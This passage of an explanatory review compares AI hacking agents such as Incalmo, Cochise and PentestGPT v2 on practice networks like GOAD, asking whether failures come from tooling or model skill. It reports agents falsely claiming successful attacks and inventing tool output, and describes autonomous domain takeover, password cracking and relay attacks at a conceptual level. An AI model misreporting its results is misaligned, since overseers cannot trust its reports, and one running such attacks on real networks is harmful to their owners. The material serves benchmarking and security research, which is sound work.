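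The objection is that Singer and colleagues supplied the missing skill themselves. They wrote into Incalmo which exploit matches which flaw, which settings a scan needs and how to interpret the output. A model using Incalmo doesn't choose scanner settings, so it can't get them wrong, and it can't waste an hour guessing passwords, because none of the five actions does that. So the experiment doesn't measure how well a model copes with messy tools.

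Incalmo picks the exploit and works out the route for the stolen data, so it does more than translate the model's ideas into commands. Anthropic, which took part in the research, undersells the software by comparing it to a translator.

Incalmo was also closely matched to the benchmark. In the earlier version of the study, its library held nine exploits, which Singer and colleagues say was enough for their benchmark. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new ones to threaten real networks. The score of 37 out of 40 is therefore little guide to how Incalmo would do on a network its creators had not prepared for.

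In defense of the tooling explanation, human testers also use collections of ready-made exploits, and nobody concludes that they lack skill. But a good tester can often improvise when the collection has nothing suitable, and the Incalmo results don't show whether a model can.

An estimate of what an attacker could do with a given model should include the layer's contribution, because the attacker can use such a layer too. But predicting how the model would handle an unfamiliar network requires knowing which skills are the model's own and which come from the layer.

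Anthropic later published a comparison that helps to separate the two. Given only a shell on the Equifax network, Sonnet 3.5 looked through files on its own machine, decided that the environment was too restricted and gave up. Bad tools can't explain this, since the model had a scanner and never used it on the target network. With Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 also started by working on its own machine, but the mistake did little harm. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that the model could reason about strategy once something else handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems by itself.

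Anthropic reports in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, made progress on four of nine networks without Incalmo. The company had dropped Incalmo and given its models a shell on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with standard security tools. The four networks included a type on which no earlier Claude model had succeeded with a shell. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts on the Equifax network. The earlier version of Singer and colleagues' paper had predicted that incremental model updates would not fundamentally change the results for plain shells.

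The improvement over earlier models suggests that a model with enough skill can use the plain shell, at least on some networks. But it isn't strong evidence that Sonnet 4.5 could adapt to unfamiliar situations. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account, in which the model instantly recognized a published flaw and wrote an exploit without looking anything up. The flaw dates from 2017 and is well documented, so the model may have relied on memory.

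No model obtained a critical asset on the other five networks. Anthropic saw this as a critical gap in the model's ability to run attacks mostly by itself, but also concluded that specialized harnesses become less necessary as models improve. In Booz Allen's 2026 test, however, an attack harness still made a large difference to the much newer Sonnet 5.

### When the five actions don't fit

A fixed set of actions can only handle situations that its designers foresaw. Incalmo looks for logins in common folders, so it would probably miss a password file stored somewhere unusual. If a machine has a flaw that is missing from the exploit library, the model can't attack it that way, even if it knows how. A new release of a scanner might also format its results differently, which could cause errors in the program that reads them. In such cases the system is still brittle, but the weakness is now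 in the layer between the model and the shell, and a model using the shell directly could at least try something else.

The benchmark contained few surprises of this kind, but Incalmo failed on three networks. These required scanning from outside the network and then again from a machine inside it, because some services were only visible from the inside. Singer and colleagues suspect that the models overlooked how a scan's results depend on where it starts. This is the closest thing in the study to a generalization limit, since the scan action already lets the model choose which machine to scan from. They suggest making the route finder track which machines can reach each other. That might well work, but it would move another skill from the model into the software.

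Models also left assets behind on networks they had already entered. In some attempts, the model stopped after obtaining one asset. It could often have found more paths by querying the route finder, but it did not. The team speculates that the models' training data included little about attacking networks with attack graphs.

Developers can extend Incalmo with new actions, such as a stealthier way to copy data out. But a person has to anticipate the need and write the code, so this does not help an agent that encounters something unexpected halfway through an attack. Singer and colleagues also suggest using model-run task agents for flaws that are not yet public. They tested such agents only on known flaws, so it is unclear how well this would work.

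Peng and colleagues report that most hacking agents let the model write and run Python code, because predefined commands are not enough for jobs such as forging network packets or checking for a flaw in an application's logic. Writing code lets an agent continue when no ready-made action fits, but the agent then has to choose and write the low-level steps itself, which is where the models in Singer and colleagues' shell tests went wrong.

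## Cochise: slow and temperamental tools on a simulated company network

Incalmo's five actions kept the model away from security tools. Cochise, a research agent by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito of TU Wien, gives the model a command line and leaves it to handle the tools' output. Happe and Cito published results on GOAD in 2025 and 2026, which allow a comparison of earlier and later agents on the same practice network.

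### A planner, an executor and one Linux machine

Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, simulate an attacker who already has access to a company's network. The servers in the simulated network, GOAD, run Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organization's accounts and computers. They form three domains, which are groups of accounts and machines with their own administrators. The attacker controls one Kali Linux machine on the same network and starts with a list of likely usernames and a standard list of common passwords, but no working login. Scripts imitate employees using the network, because some attacks depend on capturing users' activity.

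Cochise runs on a separate computer and sends commands to the Linux machine through a remote login. It divides the work between a planner and an executor:

1. The planner keeps a written list of tasks and findings, arranged as a tree. It picks the next task and passes it on with the background the executor needs, such as a username and password.
2. The executor writes a command, reads the output and writes another, for up to ten rounds. When a command fails, it sees the error message and can try again.
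3. The executor sends the planner a summary along with the full output. The harness then clears the executor's memory.
4. The planner updates its list and picks another task.

In the first version of the study, OpenAI's o1 planned the attack and GPT-4o carried it out. Happe and Cito ran this pair six times, for up to two hours each. The pair took over at least one account in every run, with an average of 1.8, and five different accounts across the six runs. The network has 30 user accounts.

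The journal version compared five model configurations in the same harness, again with six runs each. The o1 and GPT-4o pair came first. According to Happe and Cito's summary in the journal, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.83 accounts per run, and the models without built-in reasoning averaged 0.33. Qwen3, a small open-weight model, routinely reported successful attacks that had not happened. The numbers are small, but because the harness stayed the same, the differences came from the models or from chance.

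On average, 35.9% of the commands in the o1 and GPT-4o runs were invalid. The three runs with the highest shares of invalid commands compromised eight of the eleven accounts. Six runs are too few to suggest that invalid commands help, but they suggest that their number was not what limited the agent.

### The ten-minute cut-off

Cochise could not type into a program that was already running. The prompt therefore included an instruction to avoid interactive programs, but the models started some anyway, often by leaving something out of a command. For example, a program for opening shared folders waits for a password if the command doesn't include one, and a database program opens an interactive session if it receives no query. To prevent stalls, the harness stopped any command still running after ten minutes, but a single missing password could still use up a twelfth of a two-hour run.

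The cut-off was also needed for network listeners, which record passing traffic and never finish by themselves. A human tester watches the output and stops the listener when something useful appears. Cochise's executor received no output until the harness stopped the program, so a login captured in the first minute reached the model about nine minutes later.

A ten-minute recording was long enough to catch some activity on GOAD because its simulated users act at least once every five minutes. On a real network, an administrator might log in to a particular server once a day, and a ten-minute recording would probably miss the login. Happe and Cito acknowledge that a real network would need a harness that alerts the model to new output and lets long-running programs continue.

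The time limit can produce misleading results for jobs that are merely slow. In one log reproduced in Happe and Cito's (2026) replication report for *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, the agent began by scanning every port on the network and ran out of time. The harness returned the output so far and kept any files the scan had written. This is more useful than a bare error message, but an agent that overlooks that the scan is incomplete could rule out a machine it never examined. The prompt in the replication report does explain that output may be incomplete. It gives the limit as roughly five minutes, so the agents may not all have had the same amount of time.

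In early tests, the agent installed OpenVAS, a vulnerability scanner, and the database it requires, then began an update that can take up to six hours. This would be sensible on a week-long assignment, but the runs lasted only two hours, so Happe and Cito banned OpenVAS. The agent switched to a faster scanner that could do part of the same work. The ban made the experiment practical, but it also removed a chance to see whether the agent could start a long job, work on something else and come back for the result.

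### Wrong parameters and misleading errors

The executor used 72 different tools in the six runs. Error rates varied widely between them:

| Tool | Purpose | Calls | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| nmap | Scan the network | 46 | 17% |
| smbclient | Open shared folders | 231 | 19% |
| netexec | Test logins and query Windows machines | 244 | 47% |
| impacket-mssqlclient | Query databases | 32 | 69% |
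| hashcat | Crack passwords | 34 | 94% |

Happe and Cito distinguish errors that a tool rejects at once, such as an invented option, from errors that it accepts, which are harder to diagnose. For example, some tools expect spaces between the names of several machines. If the model uses commas, the tool treats the whole list as one name, fails to find it and reports a network error. This could lead the model to troubleshoot the network instead of correcting its command. Many security tools also report a wrong password as a connection problem.

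The opposite mistake occurs on servers that allow guest logins. These accept any username and password, so a made-up login seems to work. Happe and Cito's prompt warned the models about guest accounts and told them to assume the network itself was working. A model without these hints might have done worse.

Hashcat failed for more than one reason. The program guesses passwords and checks each guess against a hash, a scrambled form of the real password, which must be in exactly the right format. The planner sometimes told the executor to crack a particular user's hash but left out the hash itself. The executor then searched the Linux machine for a saved copy or tried to capture the hash again, and some of its commands contained only a placeholder for the hash. These appear in the log as bad commands, although the original fault was in the handover between planner and executor. When hashcat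 failed, the executor often switched to another password cracker.

Tools that had changed since the models' training caused other problems. Kali Linux includes both netexec and its unstable predecessor, crackmapexec, so the prompt told the models to use netexec. Kali also gives a family of tools names that differ from those in their documentation, and the prompt explained this too. Happe and Cito doubt that adding such hints by hand is workable in the long term, since someone has to discover each problem first.

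### Repairs, and what they depended on

GPT-4o had outdated knowledge of ldapsearch, a program for looking up accounts. It put `-h` before the server's address, where the program now expects `-H`. By luck, `-h` makes ldapsearch print its help page, which gave the executor what it needed to correct the command.

The executor also installed missing tools by itself. When it could not open the graphical program normally used to explore data about the network, it installed a text-based tool and read the raw data instead. If the executor failed to fix a problem, the o1 planner could often suggest another approach. The agent was therefore less rigid than its error rate would suggest.

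Repairs worked best when the error message was clear. The same model recovered after reading a help page but got lost after reading a false report of a network fault. This points to a gap in the tooling, and better error messages would probably have helped. But an experienced tester would start to doubt a command that failed while others reached the same machine, so the model was also partly responsible.

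The harness cleared the executor's memory after every task, which made repairs less useful. The executor might work out how to use a tool and then have to work it out again for the next task.

Better tools would not have prevented all the failures. Professional penetration testers reviewed the logs and noted attacks that almost worked, which Happe and Cito list in the replication report. In one kind, the agent chose the right server but paired it with the wrong domain. In another, it listed accounts whose descriptions contained their passwords but did not notice the passwords, even though they were in the output and nothing had timed out or crashed. The agent also prepared a phishing campaign on a network that had no outgoing mail server and no real users.

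In every run, the planner got stuck at least once on an unproductive idea, sometimes giving the executor the same task more than five times in a row. A frequent example was trying to decrypt a Windows password on the Linux machine. Happe and Cito suggest also giving the agent a Windows machine, since many tools for attacking Active Directory run best there. That would fix one problem with its tools, but the planner would still need to detect when to give up on an idea.

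### Traffic that does not wait for the next turn

A listener with a time limit works if the agent can read the recording afterwards, but it is less suitable when the attacker has to respond while the traffic is passing. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, September 2025) reports tests of this kind on practice machines outside GOAD, comparing three general models (GPT-4, Claude and Gemini) with three specialized agents (AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal). Every agent scored 0% on the tasks involving man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker gets between two computers to read or alter what they send each other.

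Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the turn-based loop, which makes it hard for an agent to do several things in parallel or react within a fraction of a second. An event may be over before the model has read about it and chosen a response.

Their examples suggest that speed was only part of the problem. Some agents tried to redirect traffic on networks whose settings prevented it, and others tried to read encrypted connections although the computers at either end would not trust the attacker's certificate. These attempts would have failed however quickly the agent reacted. In simulated Telnet sessions, which send passwords unencrypted, the models failed to identify login prompts even when the captured traffic contained the password.

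Huang and colleagues then added software that watched for network events and let the agent respond to them. They report that it resolved the interception failures and raised overall task completion by five percentage points for each of the three specialized agents. This appears to be strong evidence for a tooling gap, since ordinary software can handle the time-sensitive part while the model decides what to look for.

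The evidence has weaknesses, though. The monitoring software was one of five additions, and all three agents reportedly rose to exactly 100% of subtasks, which is suspiciously neat for agents that started between 26% and 52%. The paper also lists zero user interactions for every agent on the interception tasks, even though it describes several attempts. The 0% score is what one would expect from a turn-based agent, but the size of the improvement needs confirmation.

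### All three domains with 630 lines of code

The newer version of Cochise has 630 lines of Python, compared with 4,902 in the core of Incalmo and 9,100 in the core of CAI, another penetration-testing agent (Happe and Cito, *Cochise*, 2026). Happe and Cito intend Cochise as a simple baseline for comparing models and agent designs. Deng and colleagues had already used an earlier version this way in their work on PentestGPT.

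The planner and executor remain, and the harness still offers only a way to run commands through a remote login. The main addition is a shared store where both can record findings and compromised accounts. This should help with problems like the missing hash, because the planner's task list is no longer the only place to keep a password or hash.

Happe and Cito tested Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 five times each. Each model took control of at least one domain in every run and all three domains in three runs. In the first version of the 2025 study, the best pair of models had taken over one to three individual accounts per run.

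The number of accounts rose even more steeply. Gemini averaged about 16 per hour and Opus about 38, compared with roughly one per hour for o1 and GPT-4o. But these figures exaggerate the improvement, because an agent that controls a domain's main server can copy the login details of all the domain's users in one step, which may add dozens of accounts at once. The number of domains is a better measure of how far the agents got.

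The cost per account also fell, from an average of about $17 in the first study to 74 cents with Opus and 11 cents with Gemini in the new tests, although the same exaggeration applies. Gemini cost about a twelfth as much per hour as Opus and matched its record on domains.

Happe and Cito expect agents to need less scaffolding for a given task as models improve. They say that simpler harnesses paired with better models have gradually replaced the complex early ones. They think harnesses will remain useful for supporting smaller models, keeping comparable logs and restricting what an agent can do.

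Happe and Cito's own pilot shows that the need for a harness like Cochise had not disappeared. They tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness built for programming tasks, on GOAD. It managed an initial break-in but not a multi-stage compromise. Happe and Cito point out that mini-SWE-agent lacks a way to manage a long sequence of work, which Cochise's planner provides. They also caution that they tested one combination of harness and model at one point in time, so a newer model might do better in the same harness.

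### GOAD in autumn 2026

By October 2026, harnesses with more built-in knowledge could take over all of GOAD with many different models. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (Dos Santos, 2026) tested nine models in NeuroSploit, an open-source penetration-testing harness. All nine took over all three domains, with median times over three runs ranging from 118 minutes for GPT-6 Astra to 182 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

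These agents had an easier start than Cochise in 2025 because they began with an ordinary employee's username and password. NeuroSploit also gave them written guidance for 22 kinds of Active Directory work and seven playbooks for longer attacks. As with Incalmo, a good result may therefore reflect knowledge in the harness as well as the model's skill.

Dos Santos also ran three Claude models with a plain shell and no playbooks. They had the same tools and starting login, plus a description of the network. The table shows how many of 14 attack techniques each model completed, with partial credit for unfinished attempts:

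| Model | With NeuroSploit | Plain shell |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 21% |

The plain-shell scores rose with each newer model, while the NeuroSploit scores were already near the maximum. An attack can succeed despite a low score, because an attacker needs only one working route. Someone who takes a domain with five techniques has no reason to try the other nine. Opus 4.7 completed only 39% of the techniques with a plain shell, yet it usually took all three domains in Cochise, which has no playbooks. This suggests that a way to keep track of the work may be enough to make up much of the difference, although the two studies used different starting points and measures.

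The results also cover relay attacks, which require the attacker to forward one server's login attempt to another server as it happens. All three Claude models completed such an attack in NeuroSploit, and none did with a plain shell. NeuroSploit provided both a program that handled the traffic and instructions for using it, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Old problems with tools still appeared. Opus 4.6 failed one stage in each of two long attacks because it used the wrong syntax. Each time, it corrected the mistake on its next try, but the stage's time limit had run out. With a longer limit, the same model might have completed both stages.

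Without NeuroSploit's checks, the Claude models also reported seven to nine nonexistent vulnerabilities per run. About a third of these false reports came from misreading errors, such as treating a failed connection as proof of access. Slightly more were based on tool output the models had invented, which the EnIGMA paper had called soliloquizing two years earlier. NeuroSploit required the actual output before it accepted a finding and had a second model check the claim.

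One independent researcher conducted the study, which tests a single harness on a single network. The study compares the harness with a plain shell only for Claude models. It would be useful to repeat the test on a network that nobody has written playbooks for.

### Better models, a better harness or a familiar network?

One reason to attribute the improvement to better models is that the 2026 version of Cochise gives them little help. It has no library of ready-made attacks like Incalmo's, and it still lacks a full terminal. Two models from different companies also produced similar results in it. The 2025 tests had already shown that changing the model could make a large difference within one harness.

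But nobody has reported running o1 and GPT-4o in the 2026 version, or Opus 4.7 in the old one. Either test would help separate the effect of the model from that of the shared store and other changes to the harness.

Happe wrote in Netidee's *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (April 2026) that a recent build of Cochise with Gemini 3 Flash reliably took one or two of the three domains for less than two euros. The later paper reports that Cochise took all three domains in three of five runs with the same model. Changes to the harness or the length of the runs might explain the difference, but with so few runs it could also be luck.

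GOAD is also public, with walkthroughs online, so newer models may have learned about it in training. In 2025, Happe and Cito looked for signs of this, such as an agent using a correct password that it had no way of knowing, and found none. This check would detect an agent that skipped steps, but not one that already knew GOAD's weaknesses and went through the usual steps to reach them.

The risk has probably grown since then, because Happe and Cito published the complete logs of their 2025 runs for other researchers to study. Those logs include successful attacks and cracked passwords, and later models could have been trained on them. Testing models on a version of GOAD with the accounts renamed and the weaknesses moved would help show how much this matters.

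Even without leakage, GOAD has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between the best agents. Happe and Cito compare it to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company and call for test networks with fewer weaknesses, more layers or active defenders. AISI's harder cyber ranges meet part of that need. The Next Web reports that only four of 18 models took full control of the domain on a different network used by Booz Allen. This may be due as much to the lack of a harness as to a harder target.

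## PentestGPT v2: sorting 200 failed runs by cause

The Cochise logs contain both bad commands and bad plans, and a final score doesn't show which hurt the agent's performance more. In a February 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues tried to count the causes of 200 failed runs by five hacking agents. They attributed 42% of the failures to missing tools, wrong commands and similar gaps, and 58% to poor planning or lost information. They then built an agent, PentestGPT v2, to reduce both kinds of failure.

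### Five agents and three sets of targets

The five agents differ in design. The original PentestGPT proposes steps for a person to carry out, AutoPT is a single agent, PentestAgent and VulnBot divide the work among several agents, and Cochise specializes in Active Directory networks. Deng and colleagues ran each with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and counted the best of three attempts. They used three sets of targets:

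- XBOW: 104 web-security challenges from a company of that name, most of which take one to three steps.
- The PentestGPT Benchmark: 13 practice machines from the training sites Hack The Box and VulnHub, where the agent has to gain full control.
- GOAD: the five-server practice network, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps across several machines.

The sample included 40 failed runs from each agent. Two researchers labelled the runs independently, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed, which would be useful to know because this kind of labelling is hard. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, experts' first-round agreement was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on the step where the failure began. On that scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is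 perfect agreement.

### How to tell Type A from Type B in a log

A failure is Type A, a capability gap, if the log shows that the agent chose the right attack but could not carry it out. For example, an agent may correctly decide to insert database commands into a web form, but not have the program to do it, or get the program's syntax wrong.

A failure is Type B, a complexity barrier, if the agent had adequate tools and knowledge but lost track of what it was doing. The researchers judged whether the agent's tools and knowledge were adequate from the tools it had used successfully earlier in the run.

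| Type | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| A | Missing tool or wrong syntax | 26% |
| A | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| B | Forgetting earlier findings, such as a password | 18% |
| B | Committing to one route too early | 16% |
| B | Poor balance between exploring and attacking | 12% |
| B | Failing to connect stages that worked separately | 12% |

The table has no row for programs that wait for input or scans that run out of time, so the study doesn't show how common these failures were. *PentestAgent* (2024), which introduced one of the five agents, did list a need for user interaction among its causes of failure, along with missing knowledge and invented information.

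Type A is close to a tooling gap, but Type B is not the same as a generalization limit. For example, an agent may adapt well to an unfamiliar server but later forget a password it found there.

The rules also don't cover an agent that doesn't know the right attack exists, because Type A requires that it chose the right attack and Type B requires that it had adequate knowledge. Something like this happened on Falafel, a difficult Hack The Box machine. PentestGPT obtained a scrambled administrator password and tried 47 times to crack it. It never considered the way in, which depended on a quirk in how PHP compares certain scrambled passwords. Deng and colleagues present this as premature commitment, a Type B failure. But PentestGPT v2 got in partly because its knowledge base supplied a document about the quirk, and supplying documents is their remedy for Type A failures.

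### Documentation compared with a newer model

To check that Type A failures respond to better tooling, Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the tool documentation and usage instructions it lacked. Its score on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%. The starting score is the one PentestGPT had with GPT-4o, so the paper's own results allow a comparison with changing the model instead:

| PentestGPT on XBOW | Challenges solved | Reduction in failures |
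|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | |
| GPT-4o with added documentation | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-5 without added documentation | 42% | 21% |

PentestGPT gained more from the newer model, GPT-5, than from the documentation, but most of the other agents gained less from GPT-5. The average gain from GPT-5 across all five agents was 11.4 points, about what the documentation added to PentestGPT, and VulnBot gained only six.

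Engineers can therefore fix some Type A failures, but a better general model may also avoid them without any new hacking tools, because a model that already knows a program's syntax doesn't need the manual. Deng and colleagues largely accept this, since they count poor knowledge of tools among the weaknesses that fade as models improve.

The scores don't show which failures GPT-5 avoided, and it may also have planned better. The paper also doesn't report results for GPT-5 with the added documentation, which would show whether the two gains add up or overlap. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) suggests that extra guidance may help a newer model less. It reports results for Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, running GPT-5 on the same 104 challenges. Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two passes without security instructions, 64 and 58 with one version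 of them, and 60 and 68 with another. But these instructions were advice on how to approach security work, and a manual for a missing tool might have a different effect.

Deng and colleagues also state that better tooling resolves 68% of failures on XBOW. But the documentation removed only 15% of PentestGPT's failures, and the much larger set of tools in PentestGPT v2 removed about 30% of a basic agent's failures. The 68% is therefore more likely the share of failures that the researchers labelled Type A than the share that tools fixed.

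### Short tasks and long attack chains

On GOAD the proportions reverse, and 79% of failures are Type B. Across the three sets of targets, Type B becomes the larger category once a task needs more than about five steps.

An agent on a two-step task has little to forget and few routes to choose between. In an attack across several servers, it may need a password it found dozens of commands earlier, and it can lose track of that password even if every command runs correctly. A wrong command often produces an error message, so the agent can try again, but it gets no such warning when it forgets something. GOAD and XBOW also differ in environment as well as length, since GOAD is a Windows network and XBOW consists of web applications.

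The overall split of 42% to 58% therefore depends on the mix of targets. XBOW accounts for 104 of the 122 targets but at most about 62% of the sampled runs, because with a larger share its Type A failures alone would have pushed the total above 42%. More XBOW runs in the sample would have made missing tools look like the main problem, while more GOAD runs would have raised the share of planning failures even further.

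### How PentestGPT v2 estimates difficulty

Deng and colleagues trace Type B failures to one missing ability: the agents can't judge how hard a task is while they are working on it. A human tester who has failed with five different exploits knows to try something else. PentestGPT v2 imitates this by keeping a tree of possible attacks and calculating a difficulty score for each branch:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

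All four quantities run from 0 to 1. H is the model's estimate of how many steps remain, relative to the other branches. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for a working password. C is the share of the context window already used, and S is the branch's success rate so far.

A branch that looks long (H = 0.8), rests on a guess (E = 0.3), has half the context window in use (C = 0.5) and has mostly failed (S = 0.2) scores 0.71. Because the score is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information before attacking. Below 0.3 it would attack, and between the two thresholds the model chooses. If the agent found a working password for this branch, E would rise to 1 and the score would fall to 0.50, leaving the choice to the model. The agent abandons a branch that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts.

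In a pilot study, the model's estimates of the remaining steps were off by 4.2 on average, but they ranked branches fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. The formula therefore uses relative estimates.

The score did change the agent's behaviour. On the 13 practice machines, version 2 went 5.1 steps down a route before changing course, compared with 12.4 for the original PentestGPT. It also explored more than twice as many routes per machine.

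### What each part contributed

PentestGPT v2 also has structured interfaces for 38 security tools, and a memory that stores findings outside the conversation. Deng and colleagues started with a basic agent that had only a shell, running GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, and added one part at a time:

| Configuration | XBOW | Practice machines, out of 13 | GOAD servers, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
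| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Tools added | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Difficulty-guided search added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tools made no difference on GOAD, as expected if most failures there are Type B. But each later part improved the result by only one server, and the researchers report adding the parts in only one order, so the tools might have helped on GOAD once the agent could plan.

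The XBOW results fit the theory less well. The tools added 14 points, while search and memory together added 17, even though most XBOW failures are supposed to be Type A. Deng and colleagues explain that better search also reduces wasted attempts on short tasks. That is plausible, but then a gain from better planning doesn't prove the original failure was Type B.

The basic agent was also a weak baseline. With GPT-5.2, Codex with no security features averaged 79.8% on the same challenges, according to Dhakal and colleagues, compared with PentestGPT v2's best result of 85% and average of 83%. With GPT-5.5, Codex reached 92.3%, slightly above PentestGPT v2's best result of 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. The exact gap is uncertain because Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun PentestGPT v2 and repaired about 40 of the challenges.

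Small gaps between good harnesses are common in programming too. Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested seven models in three coding harnesses. Where the study could set an upper limit on the difference between two harnesses, that limit was 2 to 5 points, though one harness led by 14 points with one model. A good general coding agent probably already has much of what PentestGPT v2 added to a bare shell.

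### The fall from 58% to 27%

The paper's introduction reports a more direct test of the theory, in which adding difficulty assessment cut the Type B rate from 58% to 27% and left the Type A rate unchanged. The paper gives no table for this result and doesn't specify which agents, models or targets it covers.

The original rates are shares of failed runs, so they add up to 100%. If Type B fell to 27% of the remaining failures, Type A would have to rise to 73%. Type A instead stayed at 42%, so the new rates add up to only 69% and cannot be shares of the remaining failures.

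The figures make sense if they still refer to the original 200 runs. Type A would then stay at 84 runs, Type B would fall from 116 to 54, and 62 runs would now succeed. Type A's share of the 138 remaining failures would rise to 61% only because there were fewer Type B failures.

Under this interpretation, nearly a third of the failed runs became successes. But at least some of those 62 runs probably went on to fail because of a missing tool or a wrong command, since an agent that plans better gets further and has more chances to make such mistakes.

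Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern in *MazeRunner*. They built an agent, also called MazeRunner, in which a separate reviewer diagnoses each failed task, and compared it with a system they call PentestGPT-V2. Planning errors appeared in 29% of MazeRunner's failed runs and 68% of PentestGPT-V2's. Faulty attack code was more common in MazeRunner's failures, at 53% to 37%, but that is only nine runs against seven. They suggest that MazeRunner more often reached the stage where its code had to work, though they caution that this was not a controlled test.

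### Runs with more than one cause

Li and colleagues allowed a run to have several causes, and their figures come to 74 labels for 56 failed runs. Deng and colleagues reported a single breakdown that adds up to 100%, which hides how causes combine. On the last GOAD server, for example, PentestGPT v2 identified the right attack but couldn't carry it out because of token limits, which cap how much text a model can process. Under the labelling rules this looks like Type A, because the agent chose correctly and failed at execution. But hitting a token limit is a problem of managing the work, which belongs to Type B.

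One way to choose a single cause is to find what *DCFA* (2026) calls the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. The rules for Type A and Type B instead classify what went wrong, without requiring evidence that the run would otherwise have succeeded.

Misread output is especially hard to classify because it can have more than one cause. If an agent has never seen a scanner's output format, a manual or a program that reads the output should help. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where neither would have. On a practice machine called Tr0ll, an agent running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 extracted an address from a program. It was a web page address, but the agent took it for a memory address and spent the rest of the run in a debugger. The agent could read the output but failed to consider another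 meaning.

The 200-run study puts misread output and missing knowledge in the same row, so we can't tell how many of those cases were failures to adapt. If all 16% were, the share that better tools could be expected to fix would fall from 42% to 26%.

PlayerTwo, the only practice machine that PentestGPT v2 could not take over, is the study's closest example of a generalization limit. The machine used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. After three failed attempts, the agent abandoned the correct route because the route's difficulty score was too high. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't distinguish a hard task from a new one. They classify the failure as Type B, although the agent also lacked knowledge, which is a sign of Type A.

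### Planning failures in newer models

Deng and colleagues argue that the root cause of Type B failures is largely independent of the model and that scaling models up won't eliminate it. In their tests, the older agents took over at most two GOAD servers even with GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.5. But the study breaks the 200 runs down by task length, not by model, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 made fewer planning errors than GPT-4o.

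Some later evidence supports them. In the failed runs that Li and colleagues reviewed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced faulty attack code half as often as DeepSeek-V3.2, but planning errors were about equally common, at 50% and 54%.

They also found that PentestGPT-V2 with Sonnet 4.5 completed 36.2% of the steps on ten new Hack The Box machines, compared with 34.2% for the general coding agent Claude Code. The small gap appears to weaken the case for difficulty assessment, but they may have tested a different system. They describe PentestGPT-V2 as built on Claude Code, which matches the public release. By default, that release directs Claude Code or Codex through three fixed stages, according to Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026). In the developers' own comparison, recorded in PentestGPT's *Automated Penetration Testing Agentic Framework Powered by Large Language Models*, the system with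 these stages succeeded in 21 of 40 attempts, and a single agent without them succeeded in 22.

Li and colleagues also dispute the original scores, arguing that the agent could find published solutions online. Deng and colleagues had excluded such solutions from its knowledge base, but that wouldn't prevent the agent from finding them through a web search. Deng's team had also entered PentestGPT v2 in a live Hack The Box season in 2025, where it solved 10 of 13 newly released machines. Official solutions were unavailable until the season ended.

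Other evidence suggests that newer models make fewer Type B errors. XBOW (2026), the company behind the 104 web challenges, tested models on cases where an agent should give up. GPT-5.5 persisted too long about half as often as earlier GPT models. XBOW sells automated testing and chose the cases itself, but it tested for persistence on dead ends, which difficulty assessment was meant to prevent. On GOAD, Claude Opus 4.6 took over all three domains within 90 minutes in the minimal harness Cochise.

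Long chains of steps no longer reliably stop agents either. Lovelace and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a newer PentestGPT framework, in which a supervisor picks tasks, an executor carries them out and ordinary software stores the findings. The system succeeded in all nine runs on three practice machines, two of which require about 14 steps. The machines have public walkthroughs, so the model may have remembered some of the solutions.

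Claude Opus 5 then failed in all three runs on Enigma, a longer Hack The Box target. It spent nearly all of its 56 to 59 tasks per run on exploring and testing, and the final records of two runs contain no task to exploit what it had found. In one of the three runs, however, recovery from a target crash had removed such a task from the record. The runs show the poor balance between exploring and attacking that the February study described.

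Forgetting was the most common Type B cause in the 200 runs, but it did not seem to be the problem in Lovelace and colleagues' tests. They found no task repeated with the same objective, although according to the PentestGPT project's documentation, older findings can drop out of the supervisor's view and lead it to repeat work. Giving the agent extra memory on the three easier machines could not raise its success rate, because it had already solved them all without forgetting anything important. The framework's database may have prevented the forgetting, so these results don't show that the models themselves have overcome it.

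Type B therefore seems too broad for a single prediction about future models. Persisting on dead ends has become less common in at least one test, and a database can prevent much forgetting, but a leading model still failed to decide when to stop exploring on a long target.

On easier tasks, at least one basic tooling problem remains after the planning failures have gone. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in a capture-the-flag set that people with AI assistance had struggled with, taking less than an hour on each. The models needed little guidance, but a person still had to step in when a program froze.

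## Evolve-CTF and NetSecGame: the same task with changed surface details

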